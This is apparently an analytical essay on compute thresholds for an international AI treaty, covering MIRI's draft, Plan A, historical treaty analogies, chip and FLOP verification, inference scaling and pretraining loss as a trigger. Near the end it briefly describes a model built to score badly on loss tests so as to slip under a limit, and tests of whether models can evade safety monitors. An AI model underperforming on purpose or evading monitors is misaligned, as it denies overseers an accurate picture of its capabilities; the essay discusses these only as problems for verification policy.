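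A threshold that kept falling would eventually cover ordinary computers. A gaming machine that performs 10^14 useful operations per second would reach 10^20 FLOP in twelve days. A limit that started at 10^24 FLOP and was lowered to match better algorithms would fall to that level in 8.4 years if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold each year, or in 3.3 years if it grew sixteenfold. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and consider such monitoring morally undesirable even if it would work.

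The threshold therefore has a practical minimum, probably not far below 10^22 FLOP. Below that, only the restrictions on research would offer any protection.

### Plan A

Plan A, from AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, would let researchers publish better algorithms instead of suppressing them. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the group, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency".

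The plan allows new training runs, although Semafor reported it as a temporary pause in frontier research. Training and experiments take place in special data centres that both governments can inspect. Other data centres may run only approved models. Nearly all code, experiments and research findings become public, while model weights stay secret, partly because a cap on outgoing data makes such large files hard to steal. The two governments agree on how fast capabilities may rise and can ban particular algorithms.

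The plan's designers accept that publication will help secret projects, and guess that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would leak. They worry more about bad regulation, because officials who depend on AI companies for information may not notice a flawed safety argument. Publication also gives companies less reason to look for new algorithms, since competitors could copy them at once. Progress would then come mainly from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

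Plan A therefore doesn't need a falling limit on training runs, but it does depend on dangerous training continuing to require a large group of chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay defending the plan, estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which is too many to enlist in secret. If production of consumer devices were on course to double, as it would by the mid-2030s at current growth rates, the plan suggests a tradable cap on the devices or chips redesigned so that they can't train AI.

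Better algorithms could arrive sooner than that. If the compute needed to train a given model fell threefold a year, the share of the world's devices needed would fall from 5–10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent in four years. Large-scale training on scattered phones would still be slow and awkward, so a hidden data centre is the more immediate worry.

That worry grew after Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026. backslashN asked whether unmonitored groups of chips might already be large enough for someone to exploit published algorithms. The commenter who expected secret projects to become easier also inferred that better algorithms may be easier to find than people had thought, which would make publication even riskier.

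A rough calculation suggests that Plan A is still viable. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take almost ten months to perform 10^26 operations, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size. After another tenfold improvement in algorithms, 1,000 chips could train an equally capable model in the same time, and they say it is unclear whether anyone would find those. At the rates measured so far, a tenfold improvement takes between several months and two years. Plan A is supposed to last a decade, so it depends heavily on discouraging research into algorithms.

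Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* raises the related objection that when the two governments ban a technique as too dangerous, its description is already public. Banned techniques accumulate, and a country that left the agreement could use all of them almost at once. As more countries acquire enough chips, more of them could do this. MIRI's approach is easier to correct if it proves mistaken, because governments can raise a compute limit that is too low but can't withdraw an algorithm that has been published.

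### The pressure to raise limits

Limits on computing have usually risen. During and after the Cold War, the United States required licences to export fast computers, because a buyer might use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The first two rows below show the speed at which a machine counted as a supercomputer. The others show the speed at which an exporter needed a licence to sell to a group of countries that included China and Russia.

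| Year of decision | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold between 1995 and 2002, mainly because ordinary machines kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, was fast enough to come under the controls, and Apple boasted about this in an advertisement. Congress had tried to slow the increases with a 1997 law that made exporters notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries, and made the president wait 180 days before raising that level. Presidents raised it anyway, and Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. The government replaced MTOPS with a new unit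 in 2006, and the limit kept rising.

Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, who studied these controls in the 1990s, argued that a workable threshold must be above the speed of machines that buyers can get regardless of the controls and below the speed needed for the uses that worry governments. Once the first speed exceeds the second, no threshold can meet both conditions.

The same test is harder for AI because both bounds move. Cheaper chips raise the amount of compute ordinary buyers can afford, while better algorithms reduce the amount a dangerous model needs. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the price of computing speed falls by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, MIRI's estimated cost for a run of 10^22 FLOP would drop from $10,000 to about $1,700 in five years. Far more hobbyists would then reach the monitoring threshold, and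 they would want it raised. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, a hundredfold gap between the two bounds would close in a little over three years. MIRI's draft would slow the fall in prices by restricting chip research.

Governments sometimes tighten a limit when they see a security reason to do so and control the supply. After the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rule. A year later, the government rewrote the rule to cover the H800. The United States could do that alone, without the buyers' agreement.

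### Who could change MIRI's numbers?

Under Article III of MIRI's draft, the Director-General of the Coalition Technical Body can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip groups that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. An emergency change lasts thirty days. Keeping it longer requires approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. The United States and China each have a veto there, and other members have no vote. Scher and colleagues want few countries involved so that the agreement can adapt quickly.

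Council members can veto any decision of the Technical Body, so one of them might be able to cancel an emergency cut on its first day. It is also unclear whether the Director-General could announce the same cut again on day 31. The emergency clause seems intended for lowering thresholds, but it does not rule out raising them, which a government might request in order to build a model for defence against cyberattacks.

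If the two powers disagree, the old number returns. What that means depends on the change they were discussing.

| Proposed change | Result of deadlock | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the ban below 10^24 FLOP | The ban stays at 10^24 | The country that gets the most capability from 10^24, unless the other's inspectors refuse its runs |
| Lower the monitoring threshold below 10^22 | Runs below 10^22 stay unchecked | Anyone with better secret algorithms |
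| Lower the limit of 16 H100s | Groups of 16 stay unmonitored | Anyone running small, hidden projects |
| Raise the ban above 10^24 | The ban stays at 10^24 | The country with the best older models, which remain in use |

Deadlock over lowering the main ban would do less harm than one might expect, because either country can in effect lower it to 10^22 FLOP by having its inspectors refuse to approve larger runs. This would be a hostile way to set policy, and the other country would probably retaliate, but neither could use its veto to force through large runs. Nobody has a similar power over runs below 10^22 FLOP, so a country with better algorithms than it admits could veto a lower monitoring threshold and keep using them unmonitored.

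### Changing a limit without a new treaty

Most treaty amendments bind only the states that ratify them, and ratification can take years. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure. Its parties can "adjust" the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without ratification, normally six months after official notice. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

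The parties soon used this power. The original text required a 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries up to 1996. Adding a new chemical still requires an ordinary amendment. If an AI treaty divided changes the same way, members could lower a FLOP limit by adjustment but would have to ratify a new limit on inference.

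The main advantage of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure over MIRI's is that no single country can block a change. It's hard to imagine the United States and China accepting such a rule for AI, since other countries could outvote them on a matter both consider vital to their security. Lowering a compute limit would also become politically harder over time because each cut would affect more people than the last, whereas CFC cuts became easier as manufacturers found substitutes.

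The Chemical Weapons Convention gives objectors more power. Members can change its annexes by a simplified procedure if the change is purely administrative or technical. If the convention's Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect for everyone 180 days after notice of the approval. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus.

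Members added the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists in this way, after attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed a change that October. Russia objected and proposed its own, and the conference adopted versions of both in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. That was fast for a treaty, but in that time a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would make a fixed compute limit about six times weaker, and a sixteenfold gain would make it about a hundred times weaker. Countries would also argue over whether a tenfold cut in a FLOP limit was "technical".

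### A fixed schedule or expert review?

Negotiators could avoid later votes by writing the cuts into the treaty, as the original Montreal Protocol did for CFCs. Everyone would know next year's limit in advance, and a deadlock would no longer leave the old limit in place. But negotiators would have to guess g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the limit fell threefold a year while algorithms improved sixteenfold. After two years, the largest legal run would match an original run of 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 28 times the starting limit. If restrictions on research held the yearly gain to a factor of 1.2, the same schedule would needlessly reduce the largest legal run to the equivalent of about a sixth of the starting limit over the same period.

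Experts could adjust the limit based on what they observe. Under MIRI's draft, officials would evaluate models trained between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would give the experts some evidence of whether those models were improving faster than the approved methods should allow. Reviews would have to be frequent. The Montreal Protocol requires an expert assessment at least every four years, but if training efficiency tripled each year, a compute limit would weaken 81-fold in that time.

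A compute threshold can soon look wrong. IT之家 reported that Anthropic moved from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in its June 2026 recommendation, about nine months after SB 53 became law with the higher figure. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply the rules only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic notes that the compute needed to train dangerous models may keep falling, and that a threshold based on capability might then make more sense.

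A tenfold cut in that time is faster than most of the yearly rates researchers have measured, but it isn't a measurement of progress, since the company may have been correcting a number that was too high from the start. The company could also recommend a lower threshold without drawing in small firms, because the revenue and spending tests exclude them. A treaty that has to bind everyone can't exempt small firms, so each cut would meet more resistance. The case supports yearly review, and it shows that developers can learn their threshold is too high well before a treaty's members could agree to change it.

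A combination would work better than either method alone. The ban at 10^24 FLOP could stay fixed as long as inspectors find only approved techniques in the runs they check. The monitoring threshold and the permitted size of unmonitored chip groups could fall each year, down to a floor that inspectors could still enforce, unless the experts found no sign of secret progress. Negotiators should also reverse the default for emergency cuts, so that a cut lasts until both the United States and China agree to end it. Either country could then keep a needless cut in force to hold back the other, so the treaty should limit each cut to a factor of ten and bar any cut below the floor.

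## How could other states check that a limit is kept?

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, although they cannot observe the individual operations those chips perform. The formula for calculating a training run's compute from its hardware (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time) also gives the maximum compute that anyone could have used at the site.

Scher and colleagues use this arithmetic to decide how many chips people may keep unmonitored. An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format. Sixteen of them at 50 per cent utilisation perform:

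16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

Under assumptions that Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, the monitoring threshold, in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP, the prohibition threshold, in two years. Even at full utilisation, which real training runs don't achieve, they would need a year to reach the prohibition threshold.

### A second threshold, on groups of chips

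A limit on FLOP therefore also needs a limit on the size of unmonitored groups of chips. MIRI's draft sets this at 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own close to that many. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are in machines that exchange data faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit.

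The compute limit and the chip limit have to change together. If negotiators lowered the ban to 10^23 FLOP, 16 chips could reach it in 73 days. To keep the two-year delay, they would have to cut the permitted number of chips to 1.6, which in practice means one. Scher and colleagues think the chip limit might have to fall to eight even if the ban stays at 10^24 FLOP.

Whether anyone could enforce the limit depends on how small a group of chips governments can find. The table gives Scher and colleagues' views on this and their timetable for registering existing groups. The training times assume 8-bit precision and 50 per cent utilisation.

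| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Can other states find it? | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easily | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easily | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

For all but the largest groups, the target is close to the time the group would need to break the ban. But the treaty text gives each country only 120 days to locate every group above 16, so a government acting in good faith could miss the deadline by more than a year.

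Verification is weakest for groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 chips. They could pass 10^24 FLOP in two weeks to four months, and nobody knows whether other countries would notice them. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can detect the substations and waste heat. A thousand chips draw 0.7 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. To find groups of that size, governments would rely on inspections, interviews, informants and sales records, which have gaps. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would be enough for a hundred groups of 1,000.

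### Declarations and inspections

Under the draft, each country would give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its larger groups of chips and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, and broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. These rules establish the number of chips, which is the first number in the formula.

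For a run that needs approval, inspectors can use the declared code and data to calculate how many operations it should need, and compare the result with the developer's estimate. They may not take away data or storage devices, and the site keeps a log of what they look at.

The Technical Body can request checkpoints, which are copies of the model, during training and use them to test the declaration. An inspector can start from one checkpoint, repeat a short stretch of the training on trusted chips and see whether the result roughly matches the next checkpoint. If it does for several stretches chosen at random, the developer probably did the work it declared. But researchers have found ways to fake such results, so inspectors would need further tests.

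Most chips would be running existing models rather than training new ones, and inspectors would have to tell the two apart. With current methods, training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a model does, so the Technical Body could require slower network connections at sites that only run models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. This strict rule means a country would gain nothing by making its data centres hard to verify.

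Continuous monitoring on this scale has a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors, and has over 23,000 seals in place at nuclear facilities.

If a country suspects an undeclared site, it can request a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and a country can face at most 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. This is a serious flaw, because the drafters worry most about secret projects by these two countries. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it, although no member has ever requested one.

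The draft partly makes up for the veto by relying on US and Chinese intelligence services, which would also see everything the Technical Body learns. Other members have no such right, so India or France would have to trust what the United States and China told them, or collect their own intelligence.

### Measuring the compute at a known site

MIRI argues that outsiders can verify a model's total FLOP by monitoring the chips, and cites an appendix in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). The appendix describes ways to do this but also lists many unsolved problems. The main one is that there is no simple way to tell how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and how well the engineers have tuned it.

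One approach is to assume that the developer used its chips efficiently. Suppose a developer declares a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP in 16-bit format on 1,000 H100s. At 50 per cent utilisation, the run should take 21 days. If the chips were busy for 30 days, the developer may have achieved only 35 per cent utilisation, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. Or it may have finished in 21 days and used the other nine for another 3.9 × 10^23 operations, enough to take the total past 10^24. The chip-hours are the same in both cases, so inspectors who assume high utilisation will wrongly suspect honest developers whose engineers are less skilled. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers to reach the expected efficiency.

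Inspectors could instead estimate operations from electricity use. At 700 watts and 50 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 7 × 10^11 16-bit operations per joule, so 10^24 of them take roughly 390 megawatt-hours. But if 8-bit arithmetic gives twice as many operations for the same energy, the same meter reading could also mean 2 × 10^24 operations. The reading therefore only narrows the range of computations the developer could have run, and the developer then has to show the results of one of them. A third approach is to compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce.

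These approaches all use sensors outside the chips, one of six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. Two other layers, security features built into the chips and taps on the cables between them, would also observe the computation directly. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think these three could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably defeat the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

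None of the methods that are nearly ready measures FLOP. An engineer might reveal a secret run or a false declaration, but only if that engineer knows about it and is willing to talk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that good security features on chips would take two to five years, and they know of no significant progress since. Existing chips would then need to be retrofitted or replaced. External sensors could be added to chips already in use, but keeping the errors small might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total.

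Scale is also a problem, because Baker and colleagues designed their framework for activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, and they warn that smaller violations could fall within the margin of error. Two thousand H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation for three months perform about 6 × 10^24 16-bit operations, which is six times MIRI's prohibition threshold and 600 times its monitoring threshold. The framework would therefore suit a ban at 10^26 FLOP much better than one at 10^24.

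### Measurement error and the 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade over measurements close to a numerical limit. Their Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Verification had little to do with the choice of number. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but the defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of these three limits.

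A seismic station measures the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. Analysts convert their size, the magnitude, into an explosive yield with a formula based on earlier tests of known yield:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

Correcting for differences in the rock beneath the test sites caused most of the trouble. Hot rock beneath the Nevada site absorbs much of the seismic signal, while the colder rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan lets more of it through. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test without a correction would therefore overestimate its yield. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

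The US government nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Even with the best available correction, a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but van der Vink and Paine say these were all within the scatter expected if the Soviets had obeyed the limit. Seismologists usually put the uncertainty of a single estimate at about a factor of two, so a legal test of 150 kilotons could have looked like 300 kilotons.

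Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials who opposed further limits on testing exaggerated the uncertainty. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a complete test ban, so this isn't a neutral account. But whether a treaty is verifiable does depend partly on how much risk a government will accept, which measurements can't determine. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report to Congress from a project that van der Vink directed, makes this related point, and it is hard to dispute.

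The treaty's original protocol would have reduced the uncertainty. Each side was to give the other the true yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, so that analysts could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange depended on ratification, which the US Senate delayed partly because some senators doubted the measurements. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988. That August and September, each sent scientists to measure an explosion at the other's test site, and the results agreed with the correction that seismologists had already worked out. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these experiments with leading to ratification.

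A new protocol in 1990 added direct measurement. For any test planned above 50 kilotons, the other side could place instruments near the explosion and time the shock wave as it spread through the rock. It could also send inspectors to any test planned above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force that December.

Countries joining an AI treaty could avoid some disputes over measurements by calibrating them before the limits took effect. The United States and China could each train the same small model on their own chips with the other's inspectors present, and compare the operations, chip-hours and electricity used. Inspectors would then know how to interpret the measurements at each kind of site before either country had a reason to dispute them.

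Negotiators could also copy the understanding known as the "whoops" clause, which is given in full in *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. One or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either side could demand consultations about them. MIRI's draft has no such clause, although the design count and the chip count can put the same run on opposite sides of the limit. The allowance for AI should be narrower than the nuclear one, because a developer can watch the count rise and stop a run before it passes the limit, which is impossible with an explosion.

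The comparison with nuclear test limits fails on detection. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, a conference paper from the period, describes detecting and identifying explosions near 150 kilotons as easy, and only the estimation of yield as "remarkably contentious". Seismic networks could pick up explosions even below one kiloton, unless special efforts were made to muffle them. A training run may produce no signal that can be recognised from abroad. Inspectors at a declared site can measure a run more thoroughly than anyone could measure a bomb test, since they can repeat parts of it and check them. But while a seismic station in Norway could record a Soviet test without Moscow's permission, inspectors can't count the operations in a training run until they know where the chips are and the host country lets them in.

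## Is training compute still the right trigger?

A ban triggered by training compute would fail if compute no longer indicated which models are dangerous, even if inspectors found every chip and counted every operation. Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) made the best-known case against relying on compute. At the time, she headed the research arm of Cohere, which sells language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them.

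Hooker calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She asks whether bigger models are always better, and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a Cohere policy primer based on Hooker's essay, suggests that governments use other measures alongside compute, adjust thresholds over time and define FLOP more clearly. It also warns that thresholds could divert people working on AI safety from harms already happening.

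Later evidence strongly supports the claim that the relationship between training compute and capability is changing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made a large gain in mathematics through further training that used a fifth of its base model's compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training. No one has found an amount of compute at which models become dangerous, and MIRI admits that its own threshold is a guess.

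Scale still seems to matter. Epoch AI expects new capabilities to appear first among the developers who spend the most on compute. Hooker's critique is strongest against the idea that one number, fixed for years, can separate dangerous models from safe ones.

### Capability gained at inference

A trained model can often do better if it uses more computation for each answer, for example by reasoning at greater length or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so it isn't training and a training limit doesn't apply.

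Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough way to compare the two kinds of compute. Earlier research found that ten times as much inference often helps about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training. Ord's rule of thumb amounts to:

equivalent training compute = actual training compute × (increase in inference)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times its normal inference compute would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27.

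That much inference is easy to obtain for a single problem. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needs about 7 × 10^13 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Sixteen H100s could perform ten thousand times as many in about four minutes, even at a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed. MIRI's draft lets people own that many chips without monitoring. Aguirre's proposed cap on running speed, 10^20 FLOP per second, is also far too high to prevent this use.

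The rule has limits. Many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, and researchers have to find new ones before a model can benefit from more. OpenAI raised that limit a long way when it showed o3 making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference also helps most on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Unfortunately, much of AI research and computer hacking also consists of such problems.

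Heavy use of inference compute also limits the danger. If every task needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1 per cent as many tasks, so a developer with a newly trained model couldn't run millions of copies at once. That lowers the risk from mass use, but a group that wants to solve one hard problem, such as finding a cheaper way to train AI, may need only a few copies.

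It is hard to establish how much recent progress came from inference. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-4o scored 50 per cent on difficult mathematics problems and o1 scored 95 per cent, but o1 had both extra training and more time to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a broader speed-up when developers began to use more inference, more reinforcement learning and written reasoning, but these changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Results on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This suggests that the gains depend partly on what a model is allowed to use while it works, although it may also reflect that developers hadn't focused their training on such tests.

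Ord points out that if negotiators counted inference compute as well as training compute, the limit would apply to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. The same model could then be legal for a short question and illegal for a long one. Ord suggests keeping a high limit for all models and adding a lower one for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference.

MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training would have stopped R1-Zero's reasoning training. But older reasoning models would remain in use, and programmers could keep improving the software around them. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes an Anthropic model much better at programming by giving it tools. A ban on training therefore can't keep AI capabilities at the level they had reached when it began.

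### Pretraining loss as a rival

In early 2025, Ord thought the growth of pre-training might be ending. OpenAI's own figures now suggest that pre-training was about to improve quickly. OpenAI's chief scientist presents them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes pre-training loss as a shared measure of progress.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers calculate a model's loss. They take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text, then average the results. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.904 corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent, and a loss of 0.7 would correspond to 50 per cent.

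Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a stated milestone. One milestone would be a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning. Davidmanheim notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that OpenAI staff soon said they weren't yet making a specific proposal.

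#### A sudden acceleration

OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast.

METR's estimates of the ratio range from four to ten, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR also found no matching break in two indices of overall capability. Three of its researchers suggest, as a possible explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so test scores could rise while loss stayed almost flat. Their research note had less review than METR's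 usual reports.

The acceleration may also be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed this and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. According to Techkoll, Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 and the decline has sped up less clearly since, which also fits. If gw is right, extending the steep line into 2027 would be a mistake.

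Another worry is that the test data came from OpenAI's own code. Newer models train on more code, so they might predict it better without being more capable in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and found similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This makes the worry less serious but doesn't rule it out for OpenAI's models.

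#### What loss measures that FLOP doesn't

Suppose a developer finds a method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute. Under a FLOP limit, the developer could use the saved compute to train a better model. A loss limit would still stop the developer at the same loss, so it wouldn't need tightening each year to keep up with better pre-training.

Heim and Koessler favour a measure between the two, called effective compute, which multiplies the FLOP in a run by the efficiency of its methods. A run of 4 × 10^23 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the baseline would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed MIRI's limit. Effective compute keeps the advantages of counting operations only if negotiators can agree on the multiplier, which would not be easy because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely.

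Neither loss nor a FLOP count fully measures a model's capabilities. Loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods but not the effects of reinforcement learning. A cumulative FLOP count includes the compute used for reinforcement learning but doesn't measure how much the model gained from it.

#### Kaplan's objections

In a December 2026 reply to Pachocki, Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and supports sharing the data, but objects to basing a limit on it. The main objection is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, which is why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 could have almost the same loss but very different capability scores. Faisal observes that a loss limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan thinks a model's loss indicates the least it is likely to be capable of, but not the most.

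A limit would also encourage developers to train smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be less safe. Each company measures loss on its own data in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the loss curves but not their heights.

Ivanov's study suggests that a limit that held loss constant would still have allowed 52 per cent of the progress in the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). Among the 19 models, capability scores at a given loss rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The real share could be higher, since developers who couldn't improve their base models would work harder on everything else. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

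#### Could a treaty use it?

The problem of units is easier to solve. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.9 each, and another splits it into 300 tokens with a loss of 0.75 each. Both losses total 225, so the models predict the passage equally well. A treaty could use the total loss per character on agreed texts, but it would still have to specify how much of the text should be English, Chinese or computer code.

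Cheating is harder to deal with, because under a limit developers want their models to score badly. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Inspectors could briefly train a copy on ordinary text and see whether its predictions suddenly improved. To do that, they would need access to the raw model, which is much more access than they need to count chips.

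Developers also can't predict a run's loss as reliably as its compute. Scaling laws let them forecast the loss for familiar methods, but a new method needs trial runs. They could stop training when the loss reached the limit, provided inspectors were present to check it. But a government that wanted to refuse permission in advance would have only the developer's forecast. Loss would therefore work better as a second check on approved runs than as the line between legal and illegal ones.

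### Capabilities, companies or research

A trigger for an international ban should ideally be known before training, verifiable by a rival state and clear enough to write into a treaty. Training compute meets all three criteria fairly well, and each of the other candidates fails at least one.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Can a rival state check it? | Can a treaty state it? |
|---|---|---|---|
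| Training compute | Yes | At declared sites | Yes, with detailed counting rules |
| Pretraining loss | Only as a forecast | With access to the raw model | Yes, with agreed texts |
| Tested capabilities | No | With access to the model and good tests | Only until the tests wear out |
| Developer's spending | Yes, from its budget | Poorly for state projects | Yes, once "developer" is defined |
| Compute for capability research | Yes, as a plan | With access to code and job records | Only roughly |

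#### Tested capabilities

Kaplan would replace a single loss limit with several measurements of a finished model: a capability score, tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measurements track what governments fear much more closely than any count of operations does.

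The main drawback of a capability-based trigger is that the model has to exist before anyone can test it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss, so a developer can't simply forecast them from the training plan. Testing copies of the model during training would give some warning, but an ability could still emerge between tests.

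A fixed score is also hard to write into a treaty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's capability update of November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, the test no longer shows which model is better. Members would have to keep agreeing on new tests, and each could suspect the other of choosing tests that suited its own models. Results would also depend on how much inference and which tools the testers allowed.

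#### The developer's size or spending

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI rather than individual models. Epoch AI mentions company-level regulation as a way to avoid disputes over what counts as training compute. A large developer would have the same duties whether it spent its money on pre-training, reinforcement learning or software tools, and its budget is known in advance.

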